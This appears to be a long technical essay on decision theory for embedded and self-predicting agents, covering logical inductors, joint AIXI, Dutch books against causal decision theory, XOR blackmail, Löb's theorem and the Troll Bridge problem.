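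The theory describes what an agent learns in the limit and implies little about any particular round, so the guarantee may take a very long time to matter. In an example allowance schedule from the paper, the hypothesis at position i on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If the hypothesis recommending the $10 starts with nothing and has to outbid a rival that offers 0.5 for the $5, it must wait about 50 rounds when it is third on the list and about 3 × 10²¹ rounds when it is tenth.

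It does cover the cases Eisenstat thought most important, where the agent can't prove what an action is worth. For example, the value of one action might be a remote binary digit of π, and the value of another a known amount x. If the agent can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to value the first action at 1/2 and chooses it when x is less than 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues also don't judge agents by regret, the usual measure in research on bandit problems. Regret is the difference between what an agent received and what it would have received from other options, and it would make no sense as a standard for a deterministic agent. Suppose one option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the first option gets 1/2 and seems to have missed 1, but it would have got 0 if its program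 had chosen the second. Their theory counts only the rewards the agent receives, so it favours the certain 1/2. Adding random choices could keep regret low, but they do not require this, partly because an agent that minimises regret can end up minimising the rewards it gets.

In Newcomb's problem, such an agent learns to take one box, because the hypothesis that predicts the million for doing so proves accurate. Two such agents that repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. For almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could secure alone, there are agents of this kind that settle arbitrarily close to it.

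In Garrabrant's Newcomblike example, though, the theory gives the same answer as exploration. Suppose the hypotheses have enough computing time to read the day's price p. One of them can recommend the $10 and promise exactly (10 + 100p)/1000, which the agent will always receive if it takes the $10. By the same argument as before, the agent must get at least this much on average, and only the $10 yields it. So the agent settles on the $10 and its daily utility falls to about 0.010. Testing predictions makes the agent's estimates reliable, but the tests won't reveal the benefit of being predictable if a predictor can't distinguish them from ordinary choices.

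Exploring also remains dangerous. If a hypothesis repeatedly predicts a reward of 1 for some ruinous action, the agent has to try it. The harm is not visible in the formal setting, because no reward is lower than 0 and the agent ignores the effects of its choice on later rounds.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

Recent work has studied self-prediction in idealised agents with unlimited computing power, usually starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every environment a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as inputs from outside the environment, so it has no credences about them.

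*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses a single mixture of hypotheses to predict both its actions and its observations. When the agent conditions on taking an action, the hypotheses that predicted that action gain weight. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of EDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, one hypothesis might give each program an independent 0.9 probability of cooperating, and another might give each a probability of 0.1. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, then conditional on the agent cooperating, the first has a weight of 0.9, and the agent expects its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

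An earlier model, Self-AIXI, is also uncertain about its own behaviour, but keeps one mixture for its policy and another for its environment. It treats the two as independent, so supposing that it cooperates doesn't change its beliefs about its opponent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also favours a single mixture, whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. The paper argues that this lets an agent consider that other agents may share its algorithm. It presents such agents as an idealised model of AI systems that use one predictor for both actions and observations.

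The universal mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so joint AIXI never divides by zero. But the mixture's predictions can still fail to become accurate. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which the reward equals the agent's action, 0 or 1. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the mixture's predictions never converge to the correct reward. No program could generate that sequence, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one like it.

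The mixture reserves some probability for the history stopping. Rescaling its predictions so that they always add up to 1 removes this particular failure, and the mixture then eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. But this theorem covers only the observations that follow those actions. If joint AIXI always took the $5, the theorem would guarantee good predictions about the $5, but the agent's expectation for the $10 would depend on the weights of hypotheses it had never tested.

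## Should an agent's counterfactual expectations equal its conditional expectations?

An agent might calculate two expected utilities for each action. Its conditional expectation, E(U | A = a), comes from its credences alone. Its counterfactual expectation is the utility it expects if it were to take the action, which it might calculate using a causal graph, an ordering of impossible worlds or some other method. In the prisoner's dilemma against a similar program, the conditional expectation from cooperating was 2.7, while CDT, which holds the opponent's action fixed, gave 1.5.

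Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, argues that the two expectations should be equal, because an agent whose expectations differ will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. Demski first made the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) and replaced it with a more rigorous version in 2020. Both versions use "CDT" for any theory that ranks actions by counterfactual expectations, including counterfactuals about logic rather than physical causes. If the argument works, the expectations given by a theory of counterpossibles have to match conditional expectations, at least for the actions the argument covers.

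### A ticket bought and sold back

The revised argument has four premises:

1. Just before it decides, the agent gives the action a probability above zero.
2. Before it decides, the agent values bets by its ordinary credences. It therefore uses conditional expectations to value a bet that depends on its action.
3. While it is deciding, the agent values every option by its counterfactual expectation, including any bet that comes with the option.
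4. A bookmaker can offer small bets without changing the agent's other credences, including those about what it will do.

Suppose the agent in the prisoner's dilemma assigns a credence of 0.5 to cooperating. A bookmaker offers it a bet that is void if the agent defects. If the agent cooperates, the bet pays U − 1.5, so the agent wins 1.5 if its opponent also cooperates and loses 1.5 if its opponent defects.

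Conditional on cooperating, the agent is 90 per cent confident that its opponent will cooperate, so it expects the ticket to pay 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2. The ticket has an even chance of lapsing, which makes it worth 0.6. The agent buys it because the bookmaker charges only 0.2.

While the agent is choosing its action, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 0.1. The agent now has four options and compares them by their counterfactual expectations.

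| Option | Expected from the game | Expected from the ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and keep the ticket | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate and sell it | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Defect and keep the ticket | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect and sell it | 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

If the agent defects, the ticket lapses. If it cooperates, it now expects the ticket to pay 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0, because CDT assigns probability 0.5 to the opponent cooperating. Selling the ticket for 0.1 looks better whichever action the agent takes. But it bought the ticket for 0.2, so whatever its opponent does, it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had refused both offers.

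The same method works for any action whose conditional and counterfactual expectations differ. The ticket pays the difference between U and the counterfactual expectation, with the sign chosen so that the agent's conditional expectation of the payout is positive. Before the decision, the ticket is worth the probability of the action times the gap between the two expectations, but during the decision it is worth nothing.

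The bookmaker needs only the agent's two expectations and its credence in the action, all of which the agent knows as well. It doesn't need to know what the agent will do. Demski denies that the agent sells because it has learned in the meantime what it is about to do, since it makes no new observation and considering an action isn't the same as learning that one will take it. Besides, an agent that can foresee it will want to sell the ticket whatever it learns shouldn't have bought it.

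Philosophers disagree about how much a Dutch book proves. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. By that test, the familiar Dutch books for the probability axioms succeed, but the one for Reflection, a principle linking present credences to expected future ones, fails. Buying a ticket and selling it back for less loses money whatever "cooperate" means, which favours Demski. But the agent never finds both trades fair by the same standard, because it values the ticket one way before deciding and another way while deciding. A causal decision theorist can reply that the two valuations are supposed to differ.

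### Where the uncertainty comes from

Another objection concerns why the agent is uncertain of its own action. In a comment on the first version, a reader returned to the cosmic-ray problem. The left path is worth 0, the right path is worth −10, and a cosmic-ray hit subtracts 1,000. The agent would go right only if a ray had hit it, so its conditional expectation from going right is −1,010, but its counterfactual expectation is −10. In the first version, the bookmaker offered its first bet during the decision. It could exploit the gap only if that bet made going right attractive, but then going right would no longer be a sign that a ray had hit the agent. Demski answered by reversing the order of the bets and making them tiny, as in the revised version.

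But if the agent turns right only by accident, a ticket that pays when it turns right is like insurance against the accident. A critic of the revised argument pointed out that the agent sells the ticket only as part of the action it chooses. If the accident overrides that choice, the agent may still hold the ticket and collect on it, so it is no longer certain to lose. The same applies to actions that an agent takes only to explore.

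Demski concedes that such an agent may escape the Dutch book, but replies that CDT is a theory of what agents ought to do, and that under it even an exploring agent should accept the losing trades. Demski's argument is more convincing when the agent's uncertainty is logical. A logical inductor usually doesn't know which of its expectations is highest, so it can be unsure of its choice without expecting an accident. The critic still worried that the agent's expectations may change between buying the ticket and acting, while the bookmaker has to write a definite number on the ticket.

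### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

The more serious limitation comes from assuming that the action has non-zero probability. In the table below, the agent becomes less likely to cooperate, while its credence that the opponent cooperates stays at 0.9 given that the agent cooperates and 0.1 given that the agent defects.

| Credence in cooperating | Counterfactual expectation | Conditional expectation | Value of the ticket |
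|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 2.7 | 0.216 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 2.7 | 0.0024 |
| 0 | 0.3 | undefined | 0 |

The gap between the counterfactual and conditional expectations grows, but the ticket loses its value because it will almost certainly lapse. In the third row the bookmaker can charge at most 0.0024. In the last row the bookmaker can't charge anything, and there is no conditional expectation for the counterfactual one to match.

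An agent that knows its own code and can tell which action has the highest expectation will often be in the last row for every action but one. Its counterfactual and conditional expectations then have to be equal only for the action it takes. This requirement is very weak. CDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a causal decision theorist who is sure of doing so expects $1,000, as an evidential decision theorist would in the same position. They disagree about the expected value of taking one box, but the Dutch book doesn't apply to that disagreement.

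Demski tried to extend the argument using Taylor's limit, which gives an action a conditional expectation even when its probability is zero. The bookmaker pays the agent to take a worthless ticket, then offers to cancel it for a fee. Oddly, the agent prefers taking the action and paying to cancel over taking the action and keeping the ticket. But it does neither, and the bookmaker would profit only if the agent took an action it was certain it wouldn't take.

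An agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations can be equal and still be inaccurate. Garrabrant's agent, which takes the $5 every day, expects almost nothing from taking the $10. If its counterfactual expectation were equally low, nobody could sell it a losing ticket, but it would still take the $5 forever.

Demski also argues from learning. An agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move before choosing, so the agent always gets 0. Its counterfactuals might still assign a payoff of 1 to whichever move it doesn't make. Since the agent doesn't know which move it will make, it then expects 1/2 from each, however many times it has lost, and would keep playing even if it could get a guaranteed 1/4 by staying out. Demski proposes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should not contain errors that it could systematically correct, and the conditional expectation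 here, 0, contains no such error. But this argument too applies only to moves that the agent keeps making.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which a seller profits from a similar mistake. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a risk-neutral buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

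Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with probability 0.25, so he expects 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An agent that conditions on its choice therefore buys nothing. A causal decision theorist treats the boxes' contents as already fixed. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains money. The buyer's credences that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He expects at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it.

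This loses money only on average, because one time in four the buyer finds $3. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier decision. On Monday the seller, who has already made her prediction, offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer at that point views his Tuesday purchase as he would anyone else's and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

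If the seller never makes mistakes, the buyer always loses his dollar, yet CDT still values at least one box at $0.50 or more because it counts cases where he buys the full box, which the set-up rules out. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) explains CDT's failure in another puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, the same way: the agent's choice depends on the values of outcomes it knows are impossible. A conditioning agent also considers impossible outcomes, but only those it has not yet ruled out.

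### How causal decision theorists reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, in reply to defenders of CDT who might deny that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time about which box he takes, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 makes the purchase attractive to a buyer who follows CDT and profitable for her. They cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict its choice by running it.

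A buyer could be less predictable if he tossed a coin to choose a box. But when CDT is indifferent between the boxes, it permits him to toss the coin without requiring it, and a seller who sees that he is about to toss it can empty both boxes.

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) replies to a closely related problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, which also has a safe option. Solomon argues that CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral, so a causal decision theorist can either accept risk aversion and play safe, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition that favours safety. This may help when the prize is $3, but it helps less if the seller is right 99 per cent of the time and the prize is $90. The buyer then loses $0.10 on average, but according to CDT he has at least an even chance of gaining $89 and otherwise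 loses $1, so he would have to be extremely risk-averse to refuse.

CDT could also be modified to require a ratifiable choice, but none exists here. Once the buyer is sure he will take one box, the other looks better, and once he is sure he will buy nothing, both look full. Alternatively, the buyer could follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. This saves the $0.20, but doesn't help when there is only one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it more promising to let the buyer use several probability distributions and judge each option by the worst of them. One distribution makes the first box probably empty and another makes the second probably empty, so he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

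Other replies concern the Monday trade. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post about a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, starts from a principle that many causal decision theorists accept: you shouldn't choose an act if you know of a specific alternative that would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which the buyer violates when he pays to cancel. A causal decision theorist could answer that on Monday the buyer can't choose the whole sequence, only whether to pay. EDT has similar lapses, since it recommends paying in advance to be someone who takes only one of two transparent boxes, and then taking both. But the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday, whereas the agent with the boxes, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, sees the money between the two choices.

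One could also make the two expectations equal by changing the conditional one. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses the suggestion that deliberating agents should treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent would think the predictor no more likely to have filled the opaque box if it took only that box, so it would take both boxes even if it followed EDT. A Dutch book shows at most that the two expectations should agree, not which of them is wrong. Demski does not conclude that agents should simply condition, partly because a separate counterfactual expectation may protect an agent from misleading proofs about its own choice.

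### XOR blackmail

The scandal letter described earlier is a version of XOR blackmail, where XOR means "exactly one of the two". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) discusses the problem as a case against EDT. In LessWrong's version, the *termite dilemma*, an honest and very accurate predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building that exactly one of two things is true: the owner will send the predictor $1,000, or the building already has termites, which will cost $1,000,000 to fix.

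Once the owner has read the letter, she expects to lose $1,000 conditional on paying and $1,000,000 conditional on refusing. EDT therefore recommends paying, as it did for the scandal letter, even though paying does not remove termites. If her credence in termites is q, her expected loss under CDT is q × $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 more if she pays, so CDT recommends refusing.

To compare the two habits, suppose that one building in a hundred has termites, and that the predictor never errs and sends the letter whenever it would be true.

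| | Termites | No termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The owner who would pay and the owner who would refuse have termites equally often. The owner who would pay gets the letter only when her building is sound, and her policy of paying costs her an extra $990 on average. Among owners who receive letters, those who pay are far richer than those who refuse, but only because the predictor writes to payers with sound buildings and to refusers with infested ones.

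XOR blackmail is a better objection to conditioning than Newcomb's problem. David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, but argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, since functional decision theory also takes one box and doesn't manage the news. They offer a new case in which the two theories differ. The theories also differ in XOR blackmail, where EDT pays and functional decision theory refuses.

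Demski's Dutch book can't settle the matter. If the owner is undecided and has credence p that she will pay, then her credence in termites is 1 − p. Her counterfactual expectation from refusing is a loss of (1 − p) × $1,000,000, while her conditional expectation is a loss of the full $1,000,000. By Demski's argument, she should make the two equal. But they also become equal if she becomes certain that she will refuse, and then she has no conditional expectation from paying that could count as a reason to pay.

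Demski thinks XOR blackmail calls for updateless choice, since the owner's average loss depends on what she would do if she received a letter, even when none arrives. An owner who conditioned on her policy before any letter came would expect to lose $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing, so she would refuse.

### Paying for a digit of π

Termites are physical, and one might hope that conditioning on logical facts avoids the trouble. It doesn't, as one can see by replacing the termites with a digit of π that is too remote for the agent to calculate. The agent gives each possible value of the digit a credence of 1/10. The universe is a program that can calculate the digit, and it does the following:

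1. It checks whether the digit is 7. If it is, the agent loses 100.
2. It works out whether the agent's program outputs "pay" when it receives a certain message.
3. If exactly one of these is true (the digit is 7, or the agent's program pays), it sends the message. An agent that pays loses 1.

Suppose the message arrives, and the agent has read the universe's code. If its program outputs "pay", the digit is not 7, so E(U | A = pay) = −1. If its program outputs "refuse", the digit is 7, so E(U | A = refuse) = −100. The conditioning agent therefore pays. But averaged over the agent's credences about the digit, a program that pays loses 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, while one that refuses loses 10.

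The agent's credences are accurate and its probabilities need not be small, so exploration could not correct this. Every time the agent pays, it finds that the digit was not 7, as it expected.

A conditioning agent treats the digit of π and its opponent's output in the prisoner's dilemma alike, because both are mathematical facts correlated with its own output. Most people who favour cooperating would treat them differently, because if the agent's program had been one that defects, a program that resembles it would probably have defected too, but π would have had the same digits. To use that distinction, the agent has to judge what would have varied with its output, and conditioning was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

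### The tickle defence

The tickle defence is the standard reply from defenders of EDT to cases where an action is a bad sign but does no harm. In Arbital's example, a parasite that people catch from cats makes them fonder of cats. You meet a cat that a vet has declared free of the parasite. Petting it is pleasant and can't infect you, but it is evidence that you are already infected. According to the tickle defence, the infection influences you through something you can notice, such as an urge to pet the cat. Once you have noticed the urge, petting the cat is no further evidence of infection.

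Suppose 20 per cent of people are infected. The urge affects 90 per cent of infected people and 10 per cent of others. People with the urge pet the cat 80 per cent of the time and people without it 20 per cent, whether or not they are infected. Someone who doesn't take her urges into account will calculate that she is infected with probability 0.42 if she pets the cat and 0.08 if she doesn't, so she doesn't pet it. Someone who has noticed the urge will calculate a probability of 0.69 whether or not she pets the cat, so she has no reason to forgo the pleasure of petting it.

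Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, recounts that Jeffrey and then Ellery Eells tried to reconcile EDT with CDT, Jeffrey using ratifiable acts and Eells using tickles, and that Lewis and Skyrms argued that such attempts fail. More recently, Simon Huttegger has tried to reconcile the two theories with a model of deliberation, which Khan extends to further cases.

The defence works only when the misleading correlation passes through the agent's reasons. A program seems well placed to use it in such cases, since it can read its own code. Arbital makes a similar point about functional decision theory, which assumes that an agent knows its own algorithm. If infected agents have slightly different utility functions, each agent should already have learned from its own function how likely it is to be infected. In XOR blackmail, however, the termites don't influence the owner's reasons.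 The correlation exists because the predictor chose when to write, so knowing why she is inclined to pay doesn't remove it. As long as she might still pay or refuse, termites are certain if she refuses and absent if she pays, and the same reasoning applies to the digit of π.

The defence also removes correlations that supporters of conditioning want to keep. In joint AIXI's prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two hypotheses are that each program independently cooperates with probability 0.9, or that each does so with probability 0.1. While the agent is unsure which is true, it expects 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it examines its own code and learns that the probability is 0.9, its action is no longer evidence about its opponent. It then expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so it defects. It would also defect if it learned that the probability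 was 0.1. In Demski's view, something can be correlated with an EDT agent's action only if it carries information about that action which the agent lacks. EDT therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor knows no more about the choice than the agent does, which means it does so more readily than people suppose.

An agent that knows its reasons completely also knows its action, which brings back the problem of zero probabilities. Demski avoids this by having the agent choose a nonzero probability for each action and know those probabilities. If nothing else influences which action results, the action is not evidence about anything that came before it, and conditional and counterfactual expectations are equal.

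The argument's weak point, as Demski acknowledges, is the assumption that nothing else influences the action. Two distant copies of a deterministic program will always act alike, so each copy's action is evidence about the other's even when both know the probabilities they chose. Demski responds by counting the copy's action as a logical effect of the agent's own. He also proposed, as a rough general rule, that an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if conditioning on the event changes the agent's credence in that action. An agent that followed this rule after receiving the message about π would have to treat the digit as an effect of its choice, and it would pay.

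## Can a proof about the agent's own choice mislead it?

Demski doesn't recommend that agents simply condition, despite his Dutch-book argument. One reason is that an agent that respects logic can find a proof that an action is bad which is valid only because the agent would believe it. Such proofs rely on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Write □X for "X is provable" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem says that for any sentence P, if PA proves that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then PA proves P:

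□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though this implication only means that PA's proofs of P are trustworthy. If P is "0 = 1", for example, the implication amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore can't prove its own consistency unless it can also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

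### A proof that makes itself true

Demski and Garrabrant apply Löb's theorem to a simple agent in the five-and-ten problem. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5, then U = x, and if A = 10, then U = y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof where x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Since the universe returns the value of the bill the agent takes, one would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10.

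Let P be the sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof that favours the $5, so it takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A = 10" is false, and a false statement implies anything, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

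PA can carry out all five steps, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it then proves P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that the $10 is worth nothing, and it can prove this because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, though every step is correct. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a long search lets the agent find the proof.

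PA also proves, from the universe's code, that if A = 10, then U = 10. This is consistent with P, and together they imply only that A is not 10, which is true. A conditioning agent that gave probability 1 to both would have to give A = 10 probability 0, so its expectation of U given A = 10 would be 0/0.

The agent treats the two actions differently, since it takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that acts on any proof it finds about the outcomes of both actions. That agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

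The chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it proves it won't take, blocks the argument at step 2. If P were provable, the agent could also prove that it wouldn't take the $10. It would then take the $10 and get 10, which would make P false. So PA can no longer show that a proof of P would make P true.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule exposes the agent to another argument of the same kind. Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge*, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, the agent reasons in PA and its utility is

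- +10 if it crosses and PA is consistent,
- −10 if it crosses and PA is inconsistent,
- 0 if it stays.

The agent searches for proofs of what each action leads to and takes the action with the highest provable utility. It doesn't need a separate chicken rule, because if it proved that it wouldn't cross, it could also prove that crossing gives +10, so it would cross.

Now let P be "if the agent crosses, then U = −10".

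1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can easily prove that staying gives 0. So it must have crossed because it found a proof that crossing gives +10 or 0.
4. That proof and the proof of P give U two different values if the agent crosses, so PA proves that it doesn't cross. But PA can also check the agent's finite calculation and prove that it does. PA is therefore inconsistent.
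5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Dropping the second supposition, we have shown that if P is provable, then crossing leads to −10. In symbols, □P → P.
7. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent has now proved that crossing gives −10 and staying gives 0, so it stays. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge was safe.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. Demski does not object to its decision not to cross. To establish that the bridge is safe, an agent that acts only on proofs would have to prove that its own logic is consistent, which it can't do.

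One reader pointed out that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to suit each agent, and that it would be worrying anyway if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

### The same argument for a conditioning agent

An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If it gives PA a one in a million chance of being inconsistent, it should expect 10 × 0.999999 − 10 × 0.000001 = 9.99998 from crossing.

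Demski's conditioning agent gives probability 1 to everything its logic proves and 0 to everything its logic refutes. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability of staying is 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0. With P as before, the agent's logic can prove the following:

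1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent gives P probability 1. So if its probability of crossing was above 0, its conditional expectation for crossing was −10, and it would have stayed.
4. Its probability of crossing was therefore 0, and it crossed because of the chicken rule.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent gives P probability 1, expects −10 from crossing, and doesn't cross.

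The agent's calculation never uses the probability of an inconsistency. If the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001 instead of 10, crossing would be worth the risk unless the agent was more than 99.99999 per cent sure that the bridge would explode. The agent would still refuse to cross, because it would be certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

Step 3 of the argument works only if hypothetical and counterfactual reasoning are the same. On the supposition that P is provable, "if I cross, U is −10" has probability 1. The agent uses that conditional to estimate what would happen if it crossed, and so rejects crossing. If it estimated the results of its actions in some other way, it might still cross when P was provable, and the argument would fail at this step.

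Eisenstat's repair for the rigged five-and-ten market relied on the same requirement, that every proved sentence have a price of 1. In Troll Bridge, this requirement lets a proof override the agent's reasonable opinion that arithmetic is probably consistent.

Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. EDT seems to advise against smoking, even though smoking is harmless in the story. In Troll Bridge, the counterpart of the lesion is an inconsistency in the agent's logic. Demski has defended EDT against many such examples, but says his defences don't work here. The tickle defence, for instance, fails because a consistent agent can't prove its own consistency.

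Experience doesn't necessarily help either. An agent that sometimes crosses at random may not learn that the bridge is safe, because random crossing is also a dumb reason, so the troll punishes it too. The agent can then prove that if P is provable, it would cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule, and the same argument still applies.

Demski claims that an exploring agent that uses the logical induction of Garrabrant and colleagues also ends up refusing to cross, though he omits his proof of this. The agent might cross safely for a long time, getting +10 each time, until it finds the proof against crossing and stops.

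Demski says none of this requires logical omniscience, provided the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A reader objected that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a search that can prove only finitely many things. The reply was that a version of the theorem applies to bounded searches, though the details are harder to work out.

### Is the agent wrong to stay?

Some readers thought the agent was right. One restated its reasoning as follows: If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that I am consistent. But only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up.

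Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. To find out whether a move is bad, she has to work out where it leads without first assuming that only a poor player would make it.

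Demski eventually conceded that a player can sensibly expect to follow a move with other bad moves if she already has reason to think she makes that move when she is playing badly. Her reasoning goes wrong only if her sole reason for thinking the move is bad is that she expects to play badly after it. He allowed that the agent that acts only on proofs might be reasoning sensibly, since it could never have proved that crossing was safe. But he still thought the conditioning agent's reasoning was circular, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk and had no prior reason to think that crossing was foolish.

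Another reader distinguished the agent's position from an observer's. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. On this view, the agent's conditional is correct for the observer, but the agent should not use it to decide. This is close to the causal decision theorist's complaint that EDT treats the agent's own action as evidence about the world.

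One could also object that the problem is unfair, since a troll can be built to punish any agent. A reader showed that if crossing counts as dumb whenever the agent could prove it is bad, almost any way of evaluating counterfactuals leads to an explosion. Demski replied that this definition already assumes agents should evaluate actions by such proofs. The troll should punish only reasons that supporters of the criticized decision theory would themselves call bad.

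He also wants the agent to fail whatever its initial beliefs, even though it seems the agent could cross and be fine, before the problem counts against a theory. A learner that doesn't reason about proofs fails only if it starts out pessimistic about the bridge. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses by choice, the troll leaves it alone, and its optimism grows.

Demski doesn't expect real agents to meet such trolls often, and he considers whether the problem is simply too hard. One can reasonably accept that agents that demand proof should stay. This is much harder to accept for a conditioning agent, which turns down a nearly certain 10 to avoid an arbitrarily small loss.

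### Letting credences lag behind proofs

Löb's theorem applies only if a proof that crossing is bad would make the agent believe it. One way to avoid the problem is therefore to let the agent doubt what it has proved. *passing troll bridge* tries this with a modified logical inductor. In its version of the problem, crossing safely has utility 1 and staying has utility 0.5. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses to explore, and the utility is then 0.

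In a standard logical inductor, a trader can buy unlimited shares in a proved sentence, because the purchase can't lose money. If a rich trader is betting heavily that crossing turns out well and a proof appears that it doesn't, even a very small trader can place a bet so large that the rich trader's money no longer affects the price. The proof then determines the price, which determines the action, so Löb's theorem applies.

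The modification limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell in a day, based on its budget. A rich trader, the "enforcer", then buys claims on crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and spends its whole budget if the price drops to 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has money, the agent expects more than 0.505 from crossing and only 0.5 from staying, so it crosses. It would still cross if there were a proof that crossing was bad, so the argument that such a proof must exist fails.

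The result rests on an unproved conjecture that the enforcer will almost certainly stay richer than its opponents, because it starts out richer and its bets are favourable. The agent must also receive news of successful and unsuccessful crossings in an unbiased way. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, since a trader whose bets grow very fast can profit when market prices don't match what has a proof. According to the post, all the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues still hold for this market, but the solution is "horribly hacky".

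The loophole for proved sentences also affects the rigged market in which a wealthy trader keeps an agent taking the $5. *passing troll bridge* notes that once a proof appears that the $10 really gives $10, a small trader can overwhelm the wealthy one. By this argument, the traders' starting wealth alone need not keep a standard logical inductor taking the $5. The post suggests that the order in which proofs appear could instead lead any logical inductor to settle on either bill.

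Demski objects that this kind of solution is unprincipled. Bringing credences closer to what the agent has proved makes them more accurate and harder to exploit, so the agent has good reason to do it, but doing it leads to a worse decision. He would prefer an agent that fully respects logic and still crosses.
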